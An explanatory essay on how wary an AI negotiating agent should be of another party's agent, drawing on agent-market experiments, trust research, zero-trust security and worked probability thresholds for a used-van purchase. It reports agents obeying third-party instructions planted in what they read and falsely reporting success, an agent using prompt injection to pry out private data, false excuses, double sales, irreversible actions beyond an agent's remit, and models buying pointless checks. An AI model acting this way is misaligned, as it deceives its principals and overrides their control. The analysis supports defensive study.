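# When an AI agent should distrust another party's agent

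## Agents that deal with other parties' agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by taking actions such as searching websites, writing messages, placing orders and making payments. Today it usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. The term comes from law and economics, where the client of a lawyer or a broker is a principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who assess how AI agents may affect digital markets, expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, including the time and trouble of finding a seller, comparing offers and settling terms. They say users weigh the effort an agent saves them against the quality of its decisions.

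Companies already delegate bargaining to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, lists several cases. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Alibaba's Accio negotiates suppliers' prices for buyers, and FishBargain haggles for private sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Each system works for one side. When the other side also uses an agent, the first agent faces a *counterpart agent*, an AI agent that represents another party in the dealing. Unlike agents that one company assigns to a shared job, a counterpart agent follows the instructions of someone else, whose interests may conflict with those of the first agent's side.

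Nobody knows how common dealings between different parties' agents will become. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. On present trends, they expect it to arise without anyone having designed it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, considers it plausible in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on its experiments, that dealings between agents will outnumber those that involve people before people understand what makes dealings between agents go well. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that no person will ever see most of these exchanges. If so, the agent will usually have to decide whether to believe the other side.

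In bargaining, a party's *reservation price* is the most it would pay as a buyer or the least it would accept as a seller. When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the difference is the *surplus*, the gain from the deal. Any price between the two leaves both parties better off, and they haggle over how to divide the surplus. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its own reservation price and find out the other's. The seller also usually knows more about the goods, and the buyer's reservation price depends on what the buyer believes about them.

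### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market in real goods, held in December 2025, in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Anthropic recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

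The market was a Slack channel. Software cycled through the agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. The agents bargained in ordinary English, with no set protocol. Once trading began, no person intervened, and the agents did not ask their principals to approve prices or even purchases. One participant discovered at the handover that Claude had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. According to a footnote in the report, this arrangement does not reflect how Anthropic thinks agents should work in the real world.

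The agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. In one sale, the buyer's agent talked like a cowboy down on his luck, as its employee had requested. It announced that it wanted a bicycle of any kind and could spend up to $100, which revealed its maximum budget before a seller had appeared. Another agent, selling a folding bike, volunteered that the bike was about ten years old and needed some work, and suggested $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

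The participants did not know that Anthropic was also comparing models. It ran the same market four times, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The folding bike went to the same buyer for only $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent.

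Participants who got worse deals did not notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A principal who sees only the outcome has little chance of telling whether the agent bargained well, and presumably little chance of telling whether it believed something it should have doubted.

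Project Deal was a mild test of wariness, though, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The traders were colleagues who would hand over the goods in person, so a seller who lied about a snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work. The average item cost about $20, and an agent that believed every listing could not lose much on any one purchase.

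Even there, agents made false statements. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them excused its late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. The false excuse didn't affect the terms, and the outing went ahead to general satisfaction. Another party's agent can evidently say something false without planning to cheat anyone.

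### How wary an agent should be

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes the report in full. Two people with inside knowledge told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses under consideration included haggling over goods, settling customer-service disputes and negotiating a better salary offer.

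Anthropic already gives its models written guidance on how to treat other agents. According to the same report, it was also weighing how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious an agent should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". In a second retelling, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports that the company was looking for "negotiation norms" between models and hoped for agents that keep a necessary scepticism without being excessively suspicious. The company had also explored a document, signed by the user, that would confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander likens it to a power of attorney.

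All this comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The problem exists whatever the company decides, and other companies will probably face it too. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Art of the AI Deal’*, a technology newsletter, expects every other AI developer to take up the same work.

An agent has good reasons to be wary of other parties' agents. People already cheat one another in online markets. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market for testing how safely agents act for their users, is partly motivated by real cases, such as an eBay seller who mailed empty packages and Facebook Marketplace sellers who handed over goods after receiving fake payment confirmations. In the simulation, a seller's agent may overstate an item's condition, and the buyer's side may or may not inspect it. A user may also instruct an agent to exploit other traders. In one test condition,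 all five models tried to commit the same item to more than one buyer. A double sale can happen without any intent to deceive, but the second buyer still doesn't get the item.

Other experiments have found tactics that are harder to excuse. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as employment and rental contracts. Colliander reports that in one of them, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information. It used *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in a text so that a model reading it will follow them, though a human negotiator would merely find the message odd.

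Toughness alone seems to matter less. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what an agent sold or on the prices it got. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), 201 employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the others were also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that switching from Haiku to Opus improved results by about six times as much. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. This evidence gives an agent little reason for alarm just because its counterpart bargains hard.

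An agent can also be too wary. Most of the dealings that agents take over will be ordinary ones in which both parties stand to gain and nobody intends to cheat, so an agent that treats every one as a trap will miss good deals. People also delegate purchases to save effort, and they lose much of that saving if the agent comes back to them with every doubt. An agent therefore needs a way to decide how careful to be, given the counterpart, the sum at stake and the evidence, and an instruction to "be careful" does little to provide one.

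### The refrigerated van

In a fictional example, a caterer has sent an agent to buy a used refrigerated van. The agent has found one that looks right. The seller also has an agent, and the price under discussion is $21,000.

The van's value to the caterer depends on its cooling unit. The van is worth $24,000 if it is as described, but only $15,000 if the unit is failing. The seller will not go below $18,000, but the caterer's agent does not know this.

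| | Van as described | Cooling unit failing |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the caterer | $24,000 | $15,000 |
| Seller's limit | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Price under discussion | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Result for the caterer | gains $3,000 | loses $6,000 |

If the unit is sound, both parties gain from the sale. The caterer's reservation price is $24,000 and the seller's is $18,000, so the surplus is $6,000, and a price of $21,000 splits it evenly. If the unit is failing, there is no surplus. A caterer who knew the truth would pay at most $15,000, and the seller would refuse. The sale can then go through only if the caterer's side believes something false. At $21,000, the seller would gain $3,000 and the caterer would lose $6,000, leaving them together $3,000 worse off than without a sale.

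An independent inspection would cost the caterer $300, a tenth of the gain from an honest deal.

The seller's agent has now written that the unit was recently serviced, that another buyer is waiting, and that the offer ends tonight. All of this may be true, but an agent for a seller who wants to get rid of a failing unit before anyone looks at it could send the same message as an agent for an honest seller with a sound van and a second enquiry. The seller's agent may also be passing on in good faith what a dishonest principal told it. The caterer's agent cannot listen to the compressor. It can accept, haggle, ask for the service record, propose the inspection or walk away, and if the deadline is real, it has until tonight to choose.

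## What suspicion is, and what it is not

To suspect a counterpart agent is to think it more likely than usual that the agent is acting in *bad faith*, and to take the precautions that this belief warrants. A party acts in bad faith when it means to deceive or manipulate the other side, or to break the agreement. *Hard bargaining* is not bad faith, because it means pressing for the best terms by accepted means, such as a high opening price or silence about one's limit. A seller's agent that asks $21,000 for a van its principal would sell for $18,000 is bargaining hard, but it acts in bad faith if it says the van's cooling unit is sound when it knows the unit is failing.

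In everyday speech, "trusting" another agent can mean being friendly to it, doing what it asks, believing it or paying it in advance. These are different decisions, and a reason to change one is often no reason to change the others.

### Four things to grant or withhold

An agent can grant its counterpart *politeness*, *obedience* to its instructions, *belief* in its statements, and *exposure*, meaning that the agent's own principal loses something if the counterpart cheats. In the sale of the van, each can change without the other three changing.

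Politeness has almost no downside for the caterer. The caterer's agent can thank the seller's agent for its quick reply and ask for the service record in the same message, even if it expects the record to be forged. A curt tone would not change the condition of the cooling unit. If the seller's agent became abusive but sent a genuine record, the caterer's agent could answer coldly and still believe the record.

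Whether an agent should obey a counterpart depends on whom the counterpart works for, not on whether it is honest. The seller's agent may write that the caterer should pay tonight, or should not bother the garage with questions. An honest agent for the seller has no more authority over the caterer's money than a dishonest one. The caterer's agent may still do as the seller's agent asks, such as sending a delivery address, but only because this serves the caterer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how it wants its models to behave, states that Claude need not follow the instructions of an agent that is not its principal. It also states that Claude should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information. The caterer's agent can treat the request not to call the garage the same way.

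Current models often get this wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents working on a user's task read an instruction from someone else. The system prompt had told the agents never to ask anyone for confirmation, which ruled out the obvious solution. The right response was to finish the task as written, or to stop and explain why. GPT-6 Astra instead acted on the instruction and reported success in 29% of the runs in which it read the instruction, Claude Fable 5.1 in 56% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 72%.

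An agent judges each statement separately and believes it to some degree. The caterer's agent may think it likely that a garage has serviced the unit and unlikely that another buyer is waiting. If the garage's invoice then arrives, the agent will be more confident that the unit was serviced, but the caterer will still have just as much to lose.

If the caterer pays $21,000 on delivery and the unit is failing, the caterer loses $6,000. The caterer's agent can change that figure without changing its opinion of the seller. Suppose the caterer pays $15,000 on delivery and the remaining $6,000 only if the unit runs properly for a month. The caterer still gains $3,000 if the unit is sound, and loses nothing if it is failing, because the van is then worth the $15,000 already paid. If the seller instead wants the full price before delivery, the caterer could lose all $21,000, even if the seller's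 agent is just as believable as before.

An agent can therefore be entirely courteous and still believe nothing it hasn't checked. The caterer's agent should also hide its reservation price, but this common precaution has nothing to do with suspicion, because it makes sense even when the counterpart has proven honest.

### Trust, distrust and vigilance

Researchers who study organisations have drawn similar distinctions. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, a paper on medical training, quotes this definition and explains that their model separates trust from its causes and results. Believing what the other party says can therefore be a reason for trust, but it is not the trust itself.

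The model also says that a party seems trustworthy because of its ability, benevolence and integrity. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, a paper on trust in teams, gives the original definitions. Ability is skill in the relevant field. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The seller's agent has little benevolence toward the caterer, and should not have much, because it works for the seller. An agent that treated a lack of benevolence as a warning sign would distrust every counterpart it met. Whether to believe the seller's agent depends instead on its integrity and on how much it knows about the unit.

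Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies (1998) defined distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". *Distrust within protected area and natural resource management* reports that they included a tendency to see sinister intentions and a desire to protect oneself from what the other party may do. The three researchers also treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so one party can both trust and distrust another strongly, or do little of either. *Trust and distrust in interorganisational relations* (Lewicka and Zakrzewska-Bielawska, 2022) observes that a growing number of researchers lean toward this view. Others still place trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, some with a neutral zone in the middle.

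Lewicka and Zakrzewska-Bielawska surveyed owners and top managers of 400 companies in Poland. They arrived at a one-dimensional scale for trust and a two-dimensional scale for distrust, which fits the idea that distrust is more than the opposite of trust. They also suggest that competitors have little trust and much distrust, while companies that merely coexist have little of either, perhaps because they know too little about each other. Two agents that meet for the first time are usually in the same position. The caterer's agent has no grounds to trust the seller's agent or to expect it to cheat. A single scale with a neutral zone would also allow for this state, so a lack of trust is not yet distrust, whether the two are measured on one scale or separately.

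*Beyond legislation and technological design*, an article on privacy in contact tracing, uses two terms from the sociologist Carol Heimer. *Trusting strategies* reduce uncertainty by finding out more about the other party's competence and intentions. *Distrusting strategies* limit the harm the other party can do, for example through contracts and agreed penalties, and people may turn to them when information is missing or costs too much. The caterer's agent would be using a trusting strategy if it asked for the service record, which may change its belief about the other party. Holding back $6,000 for a month would be a distrusting strategy, because it limits the possible loss without changing that belief.

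Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) call the mental mechanisms people use to evaluate what others tell them *epistemic vigilance*. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes these mechanisms as weighing cues about a message's content and source to decide how much the message should count. One of the most basic mechanisms compares the message with what the hearer already believes. Vigilance comes before suspicion and does not depend on it. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) adds that people are very trusting when little is at stake, and grow warier as the stakes rise or when a speaker could profit from a lie.

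People can be vigilant toward a doubtful source without rejecting everything it tells them. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland and colleagues in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They caught more of the invalid conclusions when the source was a corrupt local politician than when it was a highly regarded member of the community. Their accuracy on valid conclusions did not differ significantly between the two sources. However, these participants had everything they needed to check the logic, while the caterer's agent has only a description of the compressor.

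### Kinds of unreliable counterpart

A counterpart can cost the caterer money without any ill intent. It may simply want a higher price and choose what to mention, as any seller's agent does. Two agents running the same model can also have opposing interests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, imagines two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. Their goals may conflict, so the caterer's agent has no reason to be less careful if the seller also uses Claude.

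The seller may also have misread the garage's invoice, and the agent may repeat the error in good faith. Whether the seller lied or made a mistake, the caterer loses $6,000 if the cooling unit is failing, and an inspection could prevent the loss.

Some agents are badly built. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that each had an owner but dealt continuously with other people and agents. These agents took irreversible actions without recognising that they had exceeded their competence. They often lost track of who could see which channel, and so disclosed information to the wrong audience. A seller's agent with these faults might promise a warranty that the seller never offered, or post the caterer's phone number where other buyers can read it.

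An attacker may also have taken over the counterpart. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on the security of agents on supercomputers, warns that hostile text may hijack a legitimate agent with correct credentials and divert it from its authorised task. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for dealings between agents of different organisations, also considers attackers who replace an agent's model or tamper with its system prompt. The seller may then be a victim too, and an agent that dealt honestly last week may now be under someone else's control.

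Finally, someone on the other side may intend to cheat. The seller may be lying through an agent that passes on the lies in good faith, or the agent may be lying without the seller's knowledge to get a better price. The caterer's agent may be unable to find out which. According to *Agents of Chaos*, agents cannot reliably tell whom someone is acting for.

None of these counterparts has any claim to obedience, although obedience does the most harm when an attacker is writing the instructions. Only insults or threats give the caterer's agent a reason to be less polite. What changes is belief and exposure:

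| Counterpart | Belief | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed in interest | Discount statements that help it bargain | Ordinary care for a purchase of this size |
| Mistaken | Doubt the statement and others with the same origin | Limit what the error could cost |
| Badly built | Confirm its promises with its principal | Also keep confidential details from it |
| Taken over | Disregard it until its principal regains control | Stop payments and reach the principal another way |
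| Ill-intentioned | Count only what others confirm | Deal with safeguards or not at all |

The caterer's agent will rarely know for certain which of these it faces, but the inspection would reveal a failing unit in every case. The diagnosis matters more for what the agent says and whom it contacts. A seller who has misread an invoice needs a correction, and accusing them of fraud could end a sale that both sides want.

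### What Claude's constitution allows

Anthropic's constitution has only a few sentences of guidance on other parties' agents. Askell and colleagues give the example of a negotiation in which Claude bargains for one person and another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, bargains for someone else. Claude should be courteous to such agents if they maintain basic courtesy too. It should use context to decide how to treat them, and can treat them with suspicion "if it becomes clear they are being adversarial or behaving with ill intent".

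Askell and colleagues permit Claude to be suspicious of another agent once its ill intent is clear. They introduce this with "for example", so they give one situation that justifies suspicion without ruling out others. The passage includes a rule for politeness and a rule for obedience, but only general advice about context and judgment for belief, and no separate guidance on exposure. Elsewhere in the document, they ask Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites and suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and in those cases it does not have to wait until ill intent is clear.

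"Adversarial" is better read as referring to conduct that goes beyond bargaining and attacks the other side's judgment or control, such as forging documents or planting instructions. It would then also cover an agent that an attacker has taken over, which may have no ill intent of its own. Every negotiator is adversarial in a weaker sense, since each extra dollar for the seller comes from the caterer. If that were enough, Claude could treat every counterpart with suspicion from the first message. That reading hardly fits the constitution, which uses an ordinary negotiation as its example, though the constitution does not explicitly draw the line between bargaining and attack.

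It is riskier to require clear evidence of ill intent before the caterer's agent can ask for an inspection, because that evidence would usually come too late. A competent cheat tries to hide clear evidence until the money arrives. The clearest evidence that the seller's agent misdescribed the cooling unit would be a van full of spoiled food, and by then the caterer would have paid.

The passage works better if the need for clarity applies only to some responses. The caterer's agent should have strong evidence before it accuses the seller's agent of fraud, since a false accusation harms an honest seller. It can propose an inspection without such evidence, since a careful buyer might want one from any seller. The general advice to use context and judgment allows this reading, but a model might treat every check as a form of suspicion and conclude that it has to wait for proof. Askell and colleagues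 expect Anthropic to provide more detailed guidance on settings with several AI models, and it would be good for that guidance to clarify this point.

### The case for presuming good faith

An agent that presumes good faith treats its counterpart as honest until it has evidence to the contrary. Levy defends this attitude for people, after two cases in which academics had fallen for deceptions. The argument has five premises:

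1. Much of what people know comes from what others tell them, and nobody has time to check more than a small part of it.
2. Most people are trustworthy.
3. Evidence about trustworthiness is ambiguous, and many honest speakers show the supposed signs of deception.
4. Someone who starts to look for such signs will find them everywhere, and will reject more honest speakers than liars.
5. People already monitor speakers without conscious effort, usually well enough to avoid exploitation.

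Levy concludes that people in well-functioning networks should question a speaker's basic sincerity only when they become aware of possible deception.

One of the two cases was a Twitter account that supposedly belonged to an anthropology professor. In 2020 the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and soon had to admit that she had invented the professor. The Twitter account had used stock photos and asked for donations through McLaughlin's own payment account. A real professor who wanted to stay anonymous might have done the same, though both looked like obvious warnings afterwards. Levy thinks the people who believed the account behaved reasonably.

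The premises are less secure for agents that bargain. Ambiguous evidence is as much of a problem in a sale as on Twitter, and an agent cannot check everything either, but nobody yet knows what share of counterpart agents is honest. The speaker in a sale also often has a direct interest in deception, as the owner of a van with a failing unit would. A language model may not have an equally effective equivalent of the unconscious monitoring on which Levy relies. Levy also accepts that the presumption would no longer hold if fraud became so common that the harm outweighed the benefits.

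Another objection to checks is that they destroy trust, but the caterer does not need the kind of trust that friends have. Levy considers "trust but verify" a contradiction, because a parent who installs cameras to watch a friend look after the children does not trust the friend. *Trust and the Goldacre Review*, an article on secure access to data, uses a similar example of a monitored babysitter. This seems right about friends, but Levy distinguishes such trust from *reliance*, which means only including another's conduct in one's plans. The caterer can rely on the seller's agent to some extent and still arrange an inspection, and an honest seller has little reason to feel betrayed.

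### The case for relying on nothing unverified

In computer security, the opposite principle has the name *zero trust*. Many organisations used to guard the border of their network and trust whatever was inside. As *Attestation is All You Need* explains, zero trust replaces this with continuous decisions about individual users, devices and services. The US standards agency NIST later formalised the approach around explicit authentication, authorisation and continuous evaluation. For dealings with another party's agent, the argument would run as follows:

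1. Valid credentials do not show that a request is honest, because attackers can steal them and insiders can misuse them.
2. An agent that has proved its identity may still act for an attacker who has hijacked it.
3. Cheats look for victims who do not check, so a generous default attracts the very people it assumes to be rare.
4. A check costs less than the losses it prevents.

An agent should therefore rely only on what it has verified, and verify again when something changes.

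The strongest reply to Levy is the premise that cheats seek out the credulous. Even if most sellers are honest today, an agent that believes every seller will attract more dishonest ones. The danger also grows when thousands of buyers use copies of the same model, because a story that deceives one copy will probably deceive many.

The premise about costs does not always hold. A $300 inspection makes sense for a van but not for a typical $12 purchase in Project Deal. Verification also has limits that spending more cannot remove. Strong authentication may prove that a message came from the seller's agent, but it does not show whether the compressor works. The caterer's agent may never learn whether another buyer exists. Even the inspector's report is somebody's word, so an agent that strictly refused to rely on anything unverified could not buy a used van.

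OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared it with the previous one. The list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, separately from harmful instructions by users or developers. The chain of command, which ranks the sources of instructions by authority, is fundamentally unchanged. A counterpart agent that planted instructions in its messages would presumably count as a manipulative third party. However, a model that resists all such instructions can still pay $21,000 for a failing van because it believed the description.

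### Where the two positions still differ

Much of the dispute disappears when the two sides say which grant they mean. Levy defends belief in what people say, and the constitution's default for other agents is courtesy. Zero trust was designed to control access, so it mainly restricts obedience and exposure. The caterer's agent can be friendly, assume for now that the description is probably true, ignore the instruction to pay tonight, and make payment depend on the inspection. Someone who presumes good faith need not object, because the agent has accused nobody, and neither need a security engineer, because no money depends on an unverified statement.

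Exposure can also change over time. *How to Count AIs* predicts that agents will hedge when they are unsure of a potential collaborator's intentions, and share more permissions as they become confident that its goals match their own. A buyer's and a seller's goals never match completely, but a caterer who has bought a reliable van from a seller might accept weaker safeguards on the next van.

Disagreement remains over how to treat strangers. *Windows of (Dis) Trust* quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in another's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. The caterer's agent has no good grounds for expecting either good will or ill will from the seller's agent. A defender of good faith would let it rely on the description, but someone who applies zero trust would not.

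The caterer's agent can avoid the choice if an inspection is available at a reasonable price. It cannot if no inspector is free before tonight's deadline and the seller refuses to defer any of the payment. The agent must then decide with only the seller's word to go on, and accepting would gain $3,000 if the unit is sound and lose $6,000 if it is failing. The better decision depends on how likely the unit is to be failing, and neither principle provides that probability.

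## How much evidence justifies distrust

The caterer's agent needs to estimate how likely the seller's side is to be acting in bad faith before it decides whether to buy, check or walk away. It starts with an initial probability and adjusts it for the signs seen so far. The right response depends on that estimate, the money at stake and the cost of each precaution. The frequencies in the van example are invented, because nobody yet knows the real ones for agent markets.

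### From a base rate to a probability

The *base rate* is the share of counterparts in a given setting who act in bad faith. It is the agent's starting estimate before it knows anything about a particular counterpart. Suppose 2% of used-van sellers act in bad faith. That is one bad-faith seller for every 49 honest ones, or odds of 1 to 49.

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a sign appears with bad-faith counterparts than with honest ones. Suppose the caterer's agent asks which garage serviced the cooling unit, and the seller's agent cannot name it. If this happens with 40% of bad-faith sellers and 10% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

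new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the seller is acting in bad faith rise from 1:49 to 4:49. Of every 53 sellers who give this answer, 4 are acting in bad faith, so the probability is about 7.5%. That is almost four times the original 2%, but the seller is still very probably honest.

The caterer's agent next asks for the invoice, and the seller's agent has none. If half of bad-faith sellers lack an invoice but only 5% of honest ones do, the missing invoice has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability of bad faith from 7.5% to about 45%, or odds of 40 to 49. An invoice would have counted in the seller's favour. Half of bad-faith sellers can produce one, genuine or forged, compared with 95% of honest sellers, so the ratio would be about 0.53 and the probability would fall from 7.5% to 4.1%.

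Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. That is doubtful here, because the garage's name is on the invoice, and an honest seller who has lost the invoice may also be unable to name the garage. Suppose a quarter of the honest sellers who cannot name the garage also have no invoice, while the figure for bad-faith sellers stays at half. The missing invoice then has a ratio of only 2, and the probability of bad faith rises to 14% instead of 45%. If half of those honest sellers had no invoice either, its absence would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 7.5%. An agent that counts overlapping signs as separate evidence can become convinced of fraud when an honest seller has only lost the paperwork.

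The evidence needed to justify distrust also depends on the base rate, not just the likelihood ratio. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) imagine an airport guard who picks out passengers by their clothing. The guard estimates that 99% of terrorists would fit the description, but so would 20% of peaceful travellers. Even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, which is far above the real rate, only about 35% of the passengers who fit would be terrorists. At any realistic base rate, almost all of them would be innocent.

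Language models can mishandle a base rate even when the prompt states it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16. Before assistant training, the models multiplied the odds by about 1.2 to 4 on average. Afterwards, five of the six overshot, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000.

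The overshoot varied with the wording, and the trained models gave more extreme odds in general, so Laubrock does not attribute all of it to the base rate. The models were also fairly small, and they judged texts rather than sellers. Still, a developer who writes "2% of sellers are dishonest" into an agent's instructions should not assume that the agent will weigh that figure correctly. Ordinary software could do the multiplication, but something would still have to supply the ratios.

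### What each precaution requires

Let *p* be the probability that the cooling unit is failing. For simplicity, we assume the unit is failing if the seller's side is acting in bad faith and sound otherwise. In practice, the agent should add the chance of an honest mistake, which would cost the caterer just as much.

At $21,000, the caterer gains $3,000 if the unit is sound and loses $6,000 if it is failing. An inspection costs $300, and for now it never errs. On average, the three options are worth:

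- **Buy without an inspection:** 3,000(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p* = 3,000 − 9,000*p*
- **Inspect, and buy only if the unit is sound:** 3,000(1 − *p*) − 300 = 2,700 − 3,000*p*
- **Walk away:** 0

If no inspection is available, walking away is better than buying when 9,000*p* exceeds 3,000, which means *p* is above one third. A $300 inspection is better than buying unseen when the loss it prevents, 6,000*p*, exceeds its price, which means *p* is above 5%. It is better than walking away when 3,000*p* is less than 2,700, which means *p* is below 90%.

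| Probability that the unit is failing | Buy unseen | Inspect first | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (base rate) | **$2,820** | $2,640 | $0 |
| 7.5% (garage not named) | $2,320 | **$2,470** | $0 |
| 14% (no invoice either, signs overlap) | $1,740 | **$2,280** | $0 |
| 45% (no invoice either, signs independent) | −$1,040 | **$1,350** | $0 |
| 95% | −$5,550 | −$150 | **$0** |

Each precaution therefore has its own threshold, which depends on what it costs and what it saves, so there is no single point at which the caterer's agent should begin to distrust the seller's agent. Asking for the invoice costs almost nothing and makes sense at the base rate. At 7.5%, the agent should pay for an inspection but not abandon the purchase. At 45%, it should walk away if it cannot inspect, but with an inspection the deal is still worth $1,350 on average. A cheap check lets the agent go ahead with deals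 that would otherwise be too doubtful, which also benefits honest sellers.

The thresholds also depend on the terms of the deal. At a price of $19,000, the caterer would gain $5,000 or lose $4,000, and buying unseen would be better than walking away if the chance of a loss were below about 56%. The inspection would be worth paying for only if that chance were above 7.5%, because the caterer would have less to lose.

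Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only in between. Real tests and inspections are sometimes wrong, which usually narrows the range where they are worthwhile. However, Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that a doctor who follows the model will test too little if it reduces graded results to yes or no.

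A test has no value for a decision if no possible result would change it. Some current models buy such tests anyway. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 simulated tasks with imperfect partners, and calculated the best choice at every step from the stated probabilities and costs. In 32 of the tasks, the best choice was to skip an optional test at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of these, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In 17 tasks, even a free test could not have reduced the expected loss, but Sonnet still bought a test in 15 of them. In another task, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

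### A good estimate and a good threshold

An agent's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about a fifth of the counterparts it gives a 20% chance of acting in bad faith should do so. Calibration is not enough for good decisions. In a market where 2% of sellers act in bad faith, an agent that gave every seller a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell one seller from another. Another agent might tell them apart well but still decide badly because it refuses to deal with any seller it rates above 3%.

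*Signal detection theory*, which grew out of research on perception, separates the two abilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge can tell cases that call for a response from cases that do not. The *criterion* is how much evidence the judge requires before responding. If *H* is the share of bad-faith sellers that an agent decides to inspect, and *F* is the share of honest ones, the usual formulas are:

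sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *c* means the agent inspects less readily.

Suppose three agents each deal with 1,000 van sellers, 20 of whom are acting in bad faith. All three agents have a sensitivity of 1.68 and differ only in their criterion. Each inspection costs $300, and each bad-faith seller who is not inspected costs the buyer $6,000.

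| Criterion | Bad-faith sellers inspected | Honest sellers inspected | Inspections | Losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.84) | 10 of 20 | 45 of 980 | $16,500 | $60,000 | $76,500 |
| Middle (0) | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | $63,600 | $24,000 | $87,600 |
| Low (−0.80) | 19 of 20 | 475 of 980 | $148,200 | $6,000 | $154,200 |

The agent with the low criterion catches almost every cheat, but it costs its principals more than the $120,000 that inspecting nobody would cost. The best criterion for this sensitivity would have the agent inspect about 61% of the bad-faith sellers and 8% of the honest ones, at a total cost of roughly $74,000. If a fifth of all sellers were acting in bad faith, the best criterion would have it inspect 96% of the bad-faith sellers and 53% of the honest ones, so a level of suspicion that is excessive in one market could be appropriate in another.

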